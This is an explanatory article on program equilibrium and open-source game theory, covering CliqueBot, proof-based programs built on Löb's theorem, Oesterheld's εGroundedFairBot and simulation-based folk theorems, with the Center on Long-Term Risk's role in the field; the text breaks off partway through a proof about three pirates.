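# Program equilibrium and open-source game theory at the Center on Long-Term Risk

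## Games between programs that can read each other's code

Open-source game theory is the study of games between agents that can see each other's code or decision procedures. The agents are usually computer programs, although a company that reads another's bylaws before dealing with it is in a similar position. Much of the research is about whether this visibility lets self-interested players cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they will not. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, has contributed to the field since 2018.

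The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting. This produces the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

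A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, receiving 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who care only about their own payoff will therefore both defect and receive 1 each, although they could have received 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

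### Program games

In the program game version, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, their actions are p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and the payoffs follow from the table as before. Programs may use random numbers, but they must eventually stop. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which gave the subject its name, ensured this by allowing only programs without loops. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

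Tennenholtz had in mind the software agents that bid for users in online auctions. His approach relies on the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. This idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on computer design in the 1940s.

Programs that ignore the opponent's code leave the original game unchanged. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, and a player who expects to face CooperateBot does best by submitting DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Since switching lowers a player's payoff from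 3 to at most 1, the pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting still gives a higher payoff against any fixed action. But the opponent's action now depends on which program a player submits, so a player who switches to defection can no longer expect the opponent to keep cooperating. Tennenholtz presented this as a precise meaning for the promise "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", which philosophers had discussed without a mechanism for it.

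Several people found this program independently. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) credits Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) later named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. McAfee's and Howard's programs had no direct access to their own text, so they each used quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own source code.

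### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, the usual name for a result stating which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. It uses the minimax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when all the others try to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. Under the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach with some combination of strategies, randomised or not, and that give every player at least their minimax payoff.

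The proof extends CliqueBot to any game and any number of players. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the intended outcome and the strategies the others would use to punish each possible deviator. The program compares every submitted program with its own text. If they all match, it plays its part in the intended outcome. If one player's program differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. Each copy receives an index identifying its player, so identical programs can take different actions.

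The intended outcome need not be fair. Suppose the common text has player 1 cooperate 60% of the time and player 2 cooperate every time. Player 2 then receives 3 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.8. Player 1 receives 3 in 60% of cases and 4 in the rest, an average of 3.4. A player who submits any other program faces certain defection and gets at most 1. Both averages are higher than that, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Player 1 could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, which would give player 2 an average of exactly 1. Below that, player 2 would do better with DefectBot. One player always cooperating while the other always defects is therefore impossible in equilibrium.

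A pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, so access to source code makes good outcomes possible without ruling out bad ones. Players who aim for different equilibria can still fail to reach a bargain.

Tennenholtz's version covers only outcomes in which the players randomise independently. Fortnow (2008) extended the theorem to correlated play, where the players' random choices can depend on one another, and to general programs, with payoffs that shrink the longer the programs run.

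### Why exact matching is fragile

CliqueBot works only if both players submit exactly the same text. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gave two examples of how easily this fails. One player might leave an extra space in the code, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". In either case both programs defect, and two players who intended to cooperate get 1 each. The same happens if one program contains an irrelevant comment or if the players use different programming languages.

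Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on a text. That is much less plausible when different organisations write their programs at different times and the programs do much more than play one simple game. A player could also give its program a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody has to draw up the list in advance and make sure that the programs on it will cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

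Most later work looks for programs that are more robust, in the intuitive sense that they respond to what the opponent's program does rather than how it is written. Oesterheld acknowledges that the literature has no formal solution concept for robustness, and one is hard to state. For example, requiring programs to treat behaviourally identical opponents alike would not make the two wordings of CliqueBot above cooperate with each other. They do not behave identically, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

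### Cooperation by proof

The first remedy was to have programs prove things about each other. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also express claims about a program's output. Barasz and colleagues published the program as FairBot and credited the central result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

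No opponent can exploit DUPOC. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, a proof that the opponent cooperates means that it does, so DUPOC never gets the payoff of 0.

The outcome is much less obvious when two DUPOCs meet, because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects if it finds none. They cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect.

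By the theorem, a proof system such as Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove the sentence for every P, for much the same reason that it cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). This is surprising because the sentence looks like something the system should be able to prove even when P is false.

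Applied to DUPOC, the argument takes four steps:

1. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".
2. If there is a proof of P, DUPOC's search will find it, and DUPOC will then cooperate, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic can prove this much simply from the program's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove P.
4. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

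The pair is also an equilibrium, because a player could get more than 3 only by defecting against a DUPOC that cooperates, which never happens.

The two programs need not be copies to cooperate. Suppose A is the statement "the first program cooperates with the second" and B is "the second program cooperates with the first". A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would make both statements true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Differences in spacing, wording and programming language therefore no longer matter. Barasz and colleagues showed that the two programs can even use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

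This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. By the same theorem, two CUPODs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD looks like the nicer program because it never takes advantage of a cooperator. In both cases the proof search works like a self-fulfilling prophecy, so a designer has to choose whether the program searches for a proof of cooperation or of defection.

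DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 3 when it could safely have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. DUPOC and PrudentBot itself pass this test, but CooperateBot fails it. For this second proof, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger set of axioms, which includes the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot could not rule out that a program like DUPOC might find a spurious proof and cooperate with DefectBot.

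Another variant from Critch and colleagues, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), looks for a proof of the weaker claim that if it cooperates, so does the opponent. This is easy to prove against an exact copy, because both halves of the claim are then the same statement, and fairly easy against a reworded version with the same logic. CIMCIC is as safe as DUPOC, and the two cooperate with each other.

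No one could run DUPOC as described so far, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so an unlimited search might never end. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016; journal version 2019) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem that still applies. Two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ, and both defect if the limits are too small for any useful proof to fit.

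A bounded search can still be very slow, because going through all possible texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues replied that the designer chooses the search order, and that a program that tries the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that two DUPOCs with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer, but in 2022 they left this as an open problem, along with how much the two implementations could differ.

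The opponent's code may be a more serious obstacle. DUPOC defects against any program whose cooperation it cannot verify within its limit, including one that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated to analyse. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld questioned which programs one can prove things about in practice. Proving that a large neural network will cooperate may be infeasible, because its behaviour comes from an enormous number of learned weights with no legible rule. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other player. Oesterheld shares that reading but calls it more metaphorical. It is unclear whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

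### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, came to this subject through its interest in how powerful AI systems might come into conflict. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), notes that one standard explanation of why rational parties go to war is that they cannot credibly commit to a peaceful settlement. AI systems may be able to inspect one another's workings more closely than people and states can, and program games are a simple model of this. The agenda also warns that better ways of making commitments could make threats more effective. CLR lists papers by Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé among its researchers' publications. Oesterheld has since moved to Carnegie Mellon University as a doctoral student and helps to run its Foundations of Cooperative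 AI Lab. The proof-based programs came from elsewhere. Critch wrote the paper on bounded proofs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the 2022 paper with Dennis and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. CLR's own line of work began with *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018), which judged the CliqueBot equilibrium "unlikely to be realized in practice" and proposed εGroundedFairBot, a program that runs the opponent's code instead of proving things about it.

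## Cooperation by simulating the opponent

A program that receives its opponent's code can run that code as well as read it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious approach is to run the opponent's program with one's own program as input and copy the resulting action. An opponent gets 3 if it cooperates with this simulator and 1 if it defects, so it does better by cooperating. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld noted that the simulator would work if one player had to submit a program first and the other could then respond to it.

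This program fails when both players submit it. The first copy runs the second to determine its move, the second runs the first for the same reason, and so on forever, so neither ever outputs a move.

### εGroundedFairBot

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld solved this by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking at the opponent at all. εGroundedFairBot has two lines:

1. With probability ε, cooperate and stop.
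2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with εGroundedFairBot as its input, and return the same action.

Here ε is a small positive number such as 0.1. When two copies play each other, the first will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again. But each program in the chain has a probability ε of stopping at line 1. The chain reaches n nested calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. They make (1 − ε)/ε nested calls on average. When ε is 0.1, the average is 9 calls, and about 0.5% of chains reach 50.

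A chain can end only at line 1, where the program cooperates. Every program further up the chain copies that action. The two players' programs start separate chains with separate random numbers, but both cooperate because every chain ends the same way.

To see that the pair is an equilibrium, suppose that one player switches to a program that defects with probability q against εGroundedFairBot. The simulation runs this program on exactly the input it receives in the real game, so it cannot behave well in the simulation and badly in the game. It defects with probability q in both. εGroundedFairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. With these payoffs, a player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. The player who switched therefore expects

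3 × [1 − (1 − ε)q] + q = 3 − q(2 − 3ε).

The opponent gains nothing by defecting as long as 2 − 3ε is at least zero, so ε can be at most 2/3. When ε is 0.1, DefectBot, which has q = 1, earns 1.3 instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

A smaller ε punishes defectors more reliably but makes the programs run for longer:

| ε | Average nested calls | DefectBot's payoff | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
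|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |

The players can use different values of ε. Any two values between 0 and 2/3 give a cooperative equilibrium, as long as at least one is above zero. Even the simple simulator, which in effect has ε = 0, cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, because the chain of simulations ends if just one of the programs sometimes stops simulating.

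Simulation also has a practical advantage over proof. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, εGroundedFairBot is easy to implement and can handle opponents that are hard to interpret. For example, it can run an opponent that is a large neural network and see what it does, without proving anything about it.

Jessica Taylor had earlier described almost the same program under the name NicerBot, and Oesterheld's paper cites that version. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It gets this probability from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle removes the infinite loop, but ε is still needed because two programs that only matched each other's probability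 could settle on any value, including zero. If two NicerBots each cooperate with probability p, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = 1. An ordinary computer can run εGroundedFairBot but cannot provide a reflective oracle. A forum comment from 2013 had already sketched a version that needed no oracle.

### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

εGroundedFairBot resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet over many rounds. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In εGroundedFairBot, the ε case corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to react to yet, and the simulation shows the opponent's "last move". None of the earlier rounds really takes place. If a chain has three nested calls, the innermost program makes the opening move, each program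 above it replies to the one below, and the real program makes the fourth move of this imaginary sequence.

The payoffs also match. Suppose a repeated game ends with probability 0.1 after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit for tat, a player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 13, or 1.3 per round. Tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 9, or 0.9 per round. DefectBot and εGroundedFairBot get these same payoffs against each other when ε is 0.1.

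Oesterheld generalised the construction to other two-player games. εGroundedπBot uses a repeated-game strategy π, which consists of an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program plays the opening move. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and applies the rule to the resulting action. If π is tit for tat, the result is εGroundedFairBot. In a game that allows different degrees of cooperation, the rule might be to cooperate slightly more than the opponent did, which could move both players towards a better outcome.

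Oesterheld proved that these programs inherit properties of the strategy they use, such as its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can score than the player using it. A player who always defects scores 4 points more than tit for tat in the first round and the same in every later round. Over ten rounds, this lead averages 0.4 points per round, which is also the gap between DefectBot's 1.3 and εGroundedFairBot's 0.9. A good strategy for the repeated game therefore yields a good program for the one-shot game. Researchers have studied such strategies extensively for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Oesterheld was unsure in the interview how much they have studied them for other games.

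The strategy π can depend only on the opponent's last move, which excludes some familiar strategies. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats the player's own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves. Grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it depends on the whole history. To compute its own last move, a program would have to simulate itself as well as the opponent. With ε at 0.1, each program would then start 1.8 others on average, and the simulations would multiply faster than the ε case ends them. The same problem arises when a program simulates two opponents in a three-player game.

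Even with two players, the restriction rules out some equilibria. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then returns either $4 or $2 and keeps the rest. If player 2 chooses each option half the time, player 1 gets $3 on average, the same as for keeping the money. Oesterheld's programs cannot sustain this arrangement. Player 1's program simulates only one choice by player 2, and since both choices are part of the arrangement, it has to send the money whichever one comes up. Player 2 can then return $2 every time without being punished.

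### Compatibility with the proof-based programs

Two players who both want robust cooperation might choose different programs. One could submit εGroundedFairBot and the other DUPOC, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that these two programs cooperate with each other. The proof again uses Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement "εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC".

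1. If there is a proof of E, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then E is true, because εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. Putting these together, if there is a proof of E, then E is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove E.
4. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and therefore εGroundedFairBot cooperates too.

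CIMCIC has an easier task because it only needs to prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. For εGroundedFairBot, this implication follows directly from the code, without Löb's theorem. Oesterheld argues that these results arise because playing against εGroundedFairBot is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

Peano arithmetic has no notion of chance, so the note represents randomness as an infinite string of random bits that the program reads. If ε is 1/8, εGroundedFairBot cooperates without simulating its opponent when the first three bits are all 0. A proof can then go through the eight possible values of those bits case by case.

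PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed PrudentBot's test to require defection against DefectBot with probability at least θ. εGroundedFairBot passes if θ is at most 1 − ε, so when ε is 0.1, θ can be at most 0.9. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.3 while εGroundedFairBot gets 0.9, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

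The note's main theorem covers DUPOC, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of these programs cooperate. Every such pair is also an equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff of more than 3 against any of the four. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of them.

The theorem assumes that the proof-based programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch had shown that two DUPOCs also cooperate when their searches are limited, but Oesterheld notes that the details of the search matter more for PrudentBot and pose open problems. Barasz and colleagues revised their paper in 2021 to say that bounded versions of its results had not yet been proved.

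### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like DUPOC, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could safely defect. Filan raised this in the AXRP interview. Most things around an agent are not agents, and Filan worried that an agent would make bad choices if it had to treat a water bottle as a possible strategic partner.

Oesterheld replied that the loss from cooperating with CooperateBot depends on where the opponent came from. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it. But if someone who knows the literature on program games submits what looks like CooperateBot, they could have picked it at random from a hierarchy of programs with CooperateBot at the bottom. The program one level up cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and each further program checks how the opponent treats the program one level below.

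Suppose the player picks CooperateBot 10% of the time and the program one level up 9% of the time. In the 10% of cases where an opponent meets CooperateBot, it gains 1 by defecting. But in the 9% of cases where it meets the program one level up, which checks for this defection, it loses 3. On average, it is worse off by 0.17.

Oesterheld added that tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it a reasonable strategy. In a repeated game, however, a suspicious player can defect once to see how the opponent responds. A program in a one-shot game cannot run this test. It would have to work out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, and it is unclear what that question means when the opponent is responding to the program's actual code.

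PrudentBot avoids the question by checking what the opponent does against DefectBot. Oesterheld considers this somewhat hacky, and the check can give the wrong answer. A program that cooperates with everyone except DefectBot passes it, so PrudentBot cooperates with that program even though it could safely defect. The 2026 forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* identifies a more general weakness of tests that run the opponent against a simple program. The opponent can detect which program it is facing, so it can behave differently in the test and in the real game.

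Filan and Oesterheld also considered a program that first looks for a proof that the opponent would cooperate even if the program itself defected. It would exploit CooperateBot and might still cooperate with a copy of itself. Oesterheld suspected that, like PrudentBot, it would need an extra assumption about the consistency of its axioms, but they did not settle this. It is also unclear how a simulator would run the opponent against "a version of me that defects".

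Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the entries in a tournament would fundamentally not work. Oesterheld would try to exploit careless entries with special checks, such as defecting against any program that never looks at its opponent's code, but sees these checks as tricks and does not find them a satisfying solution.

### Wasted computation

Filan also found the program wasteful. When ε is small, two copies of εGroundedFairBot call each other many times, and the repeated calls add no information, whereas the time that two DUPOCs need to find their proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. Compilers translate programs into instructions that a computer can carry out, and often simplify them in the process. If a compiler recognised two εGroundedπBots, it could draw the length of the chain at random, take the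 opening move and apply the replies in order, without running either program. For two εGroundedFairBots, it could just output "cooperate", because the opening move is to cooperate and every reply copies it. The compiler would only need to look for a few specific patterns, which is much easier than searching for proofs in general.

This does not help if the compiler fails to recognise the opponent, and a long running time can then change the outcome. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the result and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot can therefore defect against εGroundedFairBot just because the simulation took too long. One reader of the post suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, which it would have to share with any program it runs.

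### What "robust" means

When Oesterheld and colleagues presented their later work at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, a game theorist said it was strange that they had not formally defined "robust".

εGroundedFairBot does fit the informal sense of the word. It uses the opponent's code only to run it, so it treats two opponents alike if they act alike, as Cooper and colleagues emphasise. Extra spaces, a different programming language or a different value of ε therefore do no harm.

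εGroundedFairBot also responds proportionately to small deviations from cooperation. If ε is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, εGroundedFairBot cooperates 95.5% of the time. On average, the opponent then gets 2.915 and εGroundedFairBot gets 2.895. DUPOC would find no proof that this opponent cooperates, so it would defect every time.

It is hard to say in general which response is better. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld said that a slightly different but harmless program should still lead to a good outcome, though the game probably determines which differences are harmless. Game theory has no settled answer to how severely a player should punish an opponent who defects 5% more often. Oesterheld thinks this is why most papers leave robustness as an informal goal.

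## More players, shared randomness and private information

εGroundedFairBot has an obvious extension to three players, which is to simulate both opponents instead of one. But the simulations then multiply faster than the ε case ends them. With ε at 0.1, the tenth level contains about 357 on average.

The programs will probably never halt. Let h be the probability that a program halts. It halts if it cooperates immediately or if both programs it runs halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues showed that when ε is below 1/2, the chance of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% when ε is 0.1. Raising ε above 1/2 would avoid the problem, but the programs would then ignore their opponents most of the time.

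One simulation per program is sometimes enough to deter defection. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each cooperator gives every player $1, including themselves, and each defector keeps $2 instead. Each program can pick one of the other two at random and copy its action. If one player always defects and ε is 0.1, the other two each defect about 82% of the time. The defector gains $1 from defecting but loses about $1.64 because the others defect in response.

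This works because a defection hurts everyone, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which the programs do need to identify the first defector. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only fine one of them 3 and give the money to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2, who defects. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation further down. Player 1 then doesn't know whom to fine.

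### Drawing the time step first

Cooper began work on a solution at CLR, and Cooper and colleagues published it in 2025, when all three were at Carnegie Mellon University. Their programs decide how deep the simulations will go before running any of them. Each program receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. In the simpler version, all the programs receive the same sequence, which is called shared randomness. The program then works as follows:

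1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and call this count T.
2. If T is 0, play the opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every program, including this one, on the sequence with its first number removed, then with its first two removed, and so on up to T.
4. Treat the results as the first T rounds of a repeated game, and choose the next move using the strategy π.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the sequence begin with 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04. The third number is the first one below 0.1, so T is 2. With two numbers removed, the sequence begins with 0.04, and every program plays its opening move. With one number removed, it begins with 0.35 and 0.04, and every program responds to those opening moves. The real programs then respond to both rounds.

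All the simulations stop at the same number, so they never go more than T levels deep. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because its shortened sequence looks like any other random sequence. The programs also have access to the whole imaginary history, including their own moves, so they can use grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch, which the original εGroundedπBot could not.

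The programs still repeat many calls. With three players and T = 9, one program makes 262,143 calls, directly or through other programs. Only 27 of these are different, because there are three programs and nine shortened sequences. Without a way to avoid the repetition, the expected running time is infinite whenever at least two programs use an ε below 1/2. If the programs store each result and reuse it, the expected running time is finite. It grows only polynomially in 1/ε if the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

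### Three pirates with shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues proved that, with shared randomness, a folk theorem holds for any number of players. For any achievable payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff, some set of these programs sustains those payoffs in equilibrium if ε is small enough. Achievable payoffs include those that players reach by coordinating their random choices. This essentially matches what Tennenholtz achieved by comparing source code, but these programs only need to run each other.

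Their main example is a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. One lawyer achieves nothing against a defector, but two can enforce the split:

| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, two cooperate | 9 for the pirate with the lawyer, 10 for the others |
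| At least two hire lawyers | 9 each |
| Anyone defects, with at most one lawyer | 14 each for the first two defectors in numerical order, 0 for everyone else |

Any two pirates can limit the third to a payoff of 9 by hiring lawyers, so each pirate's minimax payoff is at most 9. Cooperation yields 10, so the pirates can sustain it by the folk theorem.

They can do so with a form of grim trigger. Each program cooperates if everyone has cooperated in all the simulated rounds, and hires a lawyer otherwise. Suppose that pirate 1 always defects and ε is 0.1. In 10% of cases T is 0, so the others cooperate without simulating anything and pirate 1 gets 14. In the other 90%, both others see the defection and hire lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 9. Pirate 1 averages 9.5, less than the 10 from cooperating. The equilibrium holds for any ε up to 1/5.

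Programs may also have private random numbers. A simulation cannot show what a program will do if its choice depends on numbers that only it has access to. The new programs therefore check whether a simulated program reads its private numbers, and can punish it if it does. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gave the example of a thief who picks one of 20 resources at random, where the others can stop the theft only by guarding the resource the thief picks. Private randomness can also be harmless, as when someone chooses a password, and Oesterheld agreed that a rule against it may be hard to coordinate on.

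The players also have to agree on the source of randomness and on ε. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer play the equivalent of a repeated game, and the theorem doesn't apply. Oesterheld described this need for agreement as a drawback that the original two-player programs did not have.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that players could create shared randomness by each putting a random string of bits in their program, which the programs would then combine into one string. No single player could bias the result as long as the others chose their strings at random. But a finite string produces only a finite number of possible sequences, so there must be a highest time step. A program that detected this step could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Long enough strings might make the step take too much computation to identify, but Cooper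 and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

Another approach is to give the players a device that runs the simulation for all of them. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, studied agents who watch a simulation of their own interaction before acting. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on until, by chance, the device does not run another. They proved that if the agents cannot tell a simulation from reality, this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, which gives another folk theorem.

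### Three pirates without shared randomness

Now suppose each program has only its own random sequence. It can still draw T and run the others on shortened versions of that sequence. But the real opponents use different sequences, so they may not do what they did in the simulation.

Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that checks the number immediately after the first one below ε and defects if that number is less than 3/4. The other programs never remove this number when they shorten their sequences, so within any one program's simulations, pirate 1 defects either in every round or in none. Pirate 2's program has at least a 1/4 chance of finding nothing wrong, and so does pirate 3's, independently of both pirate 2's result and what pirate 1 actually does.

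The others have two ways to punish, and neither works:

- **Hiring lawyers.** Both must notice the defection, which happens with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 three-quarters of the time and 10 the rest of the time, an average of 13. The overall average is 10.75.
- **Defecting.** Pirate 1 comes first in numerical order and still gets 14 for every defection. This alone is worth 10.5 on average, and the total is about 10.66.

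Pirate 1 earns more than 10 under either punishment or any mix of the two, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

The underlying problem is that a player who deviates with probability q may be noticed with probability at most q, and the others may not notice at the same time. Cooper and colleagues used this to develop a nearly exact test of which outcomes the programs can sustain.

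The programs still do better than the original εGroundedπBot, even with two players. In the earlier trust game, where player 2 returns $4 half the time and $2 the other half, player 2's program can now return $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even ones. If it returns $2 in an odd round, player 1's program detects the deviation and keeps the money.

Shared randomness is unnecessary in a large class of games, those in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. In these games, it doesn't matter whether two punishments happen together or at different times, because each lowers the deviator's payoff by the same amount either way. Cooper and colleagues proved a full folk theorem for these games without shared randomness, covering payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently and that exceed their minimax payoffs.

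The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, since a player gets $1 from taking and $3 from the other player's giving. The game in which player 1 can fine players 2 and 3 is another. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q directly. Player 3 and player 1 each notice with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each response lowers player 2's payoff by 3. The total loss is at least 6(1 − ε)q, so defecting leaves player 2 worse off as long as ε is below 1/6.

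### The limits of simulation

A different simulation-based program can sometimes succeed where these programs fail. In another trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the program returns $4. Player 2 can then keep everything a quarter of the time and earn $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always returning $4.

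Player 1 can prevent this by running player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sending the money only if the program is fair both times. The same deviation now earns player 2 about $1.69. Player 2's program can return $4 without simulating anyone, so running it twice does not start an endless chain of simulations.

Cooper and colleagues therefore asked what any program could achieve if it used the others' code only by running it. They excluded programs that deliberately run forever as a punishment, but let the rest run each other on any random numbers and test each other against further programs of the same kind. Even with this freedom, the three pirates cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness. So simulation alone cannot reproduce Tennenholtz's full theorem, which needs no shared randomness.

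The proof assigns a time step to every such program, namely the number of levels of simulation that its random numbers lead to. A player can submit a program that behaves normally at low time steps and deviates from some step t onwards. Another program can notice this only if it is at step t + 1 or later, because it has to simulate the deviator at step t. For the pirates, this leads to a contradiction:

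1. Let t be the last step for which pirate 1 has at least a 3/4 chance of being at step t or later. Suppose that pirate 1 defects from step t onwards.
2. Punishing by defection fails, because pirate 1 gets 14 at least three-quarters of the time. The others have to hire lawyers.
3. Both lawyers are necessary. Even if pirate 3 always noticed, pirate 2 would need at least a 3/4 chance of being at step t + 1 or later to make the defection unprofitable.
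4. Now suppose that pirate 2 defects from step t + 1 onwards. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 needs at least a 3/4 chance of being at step t + 2 or later.
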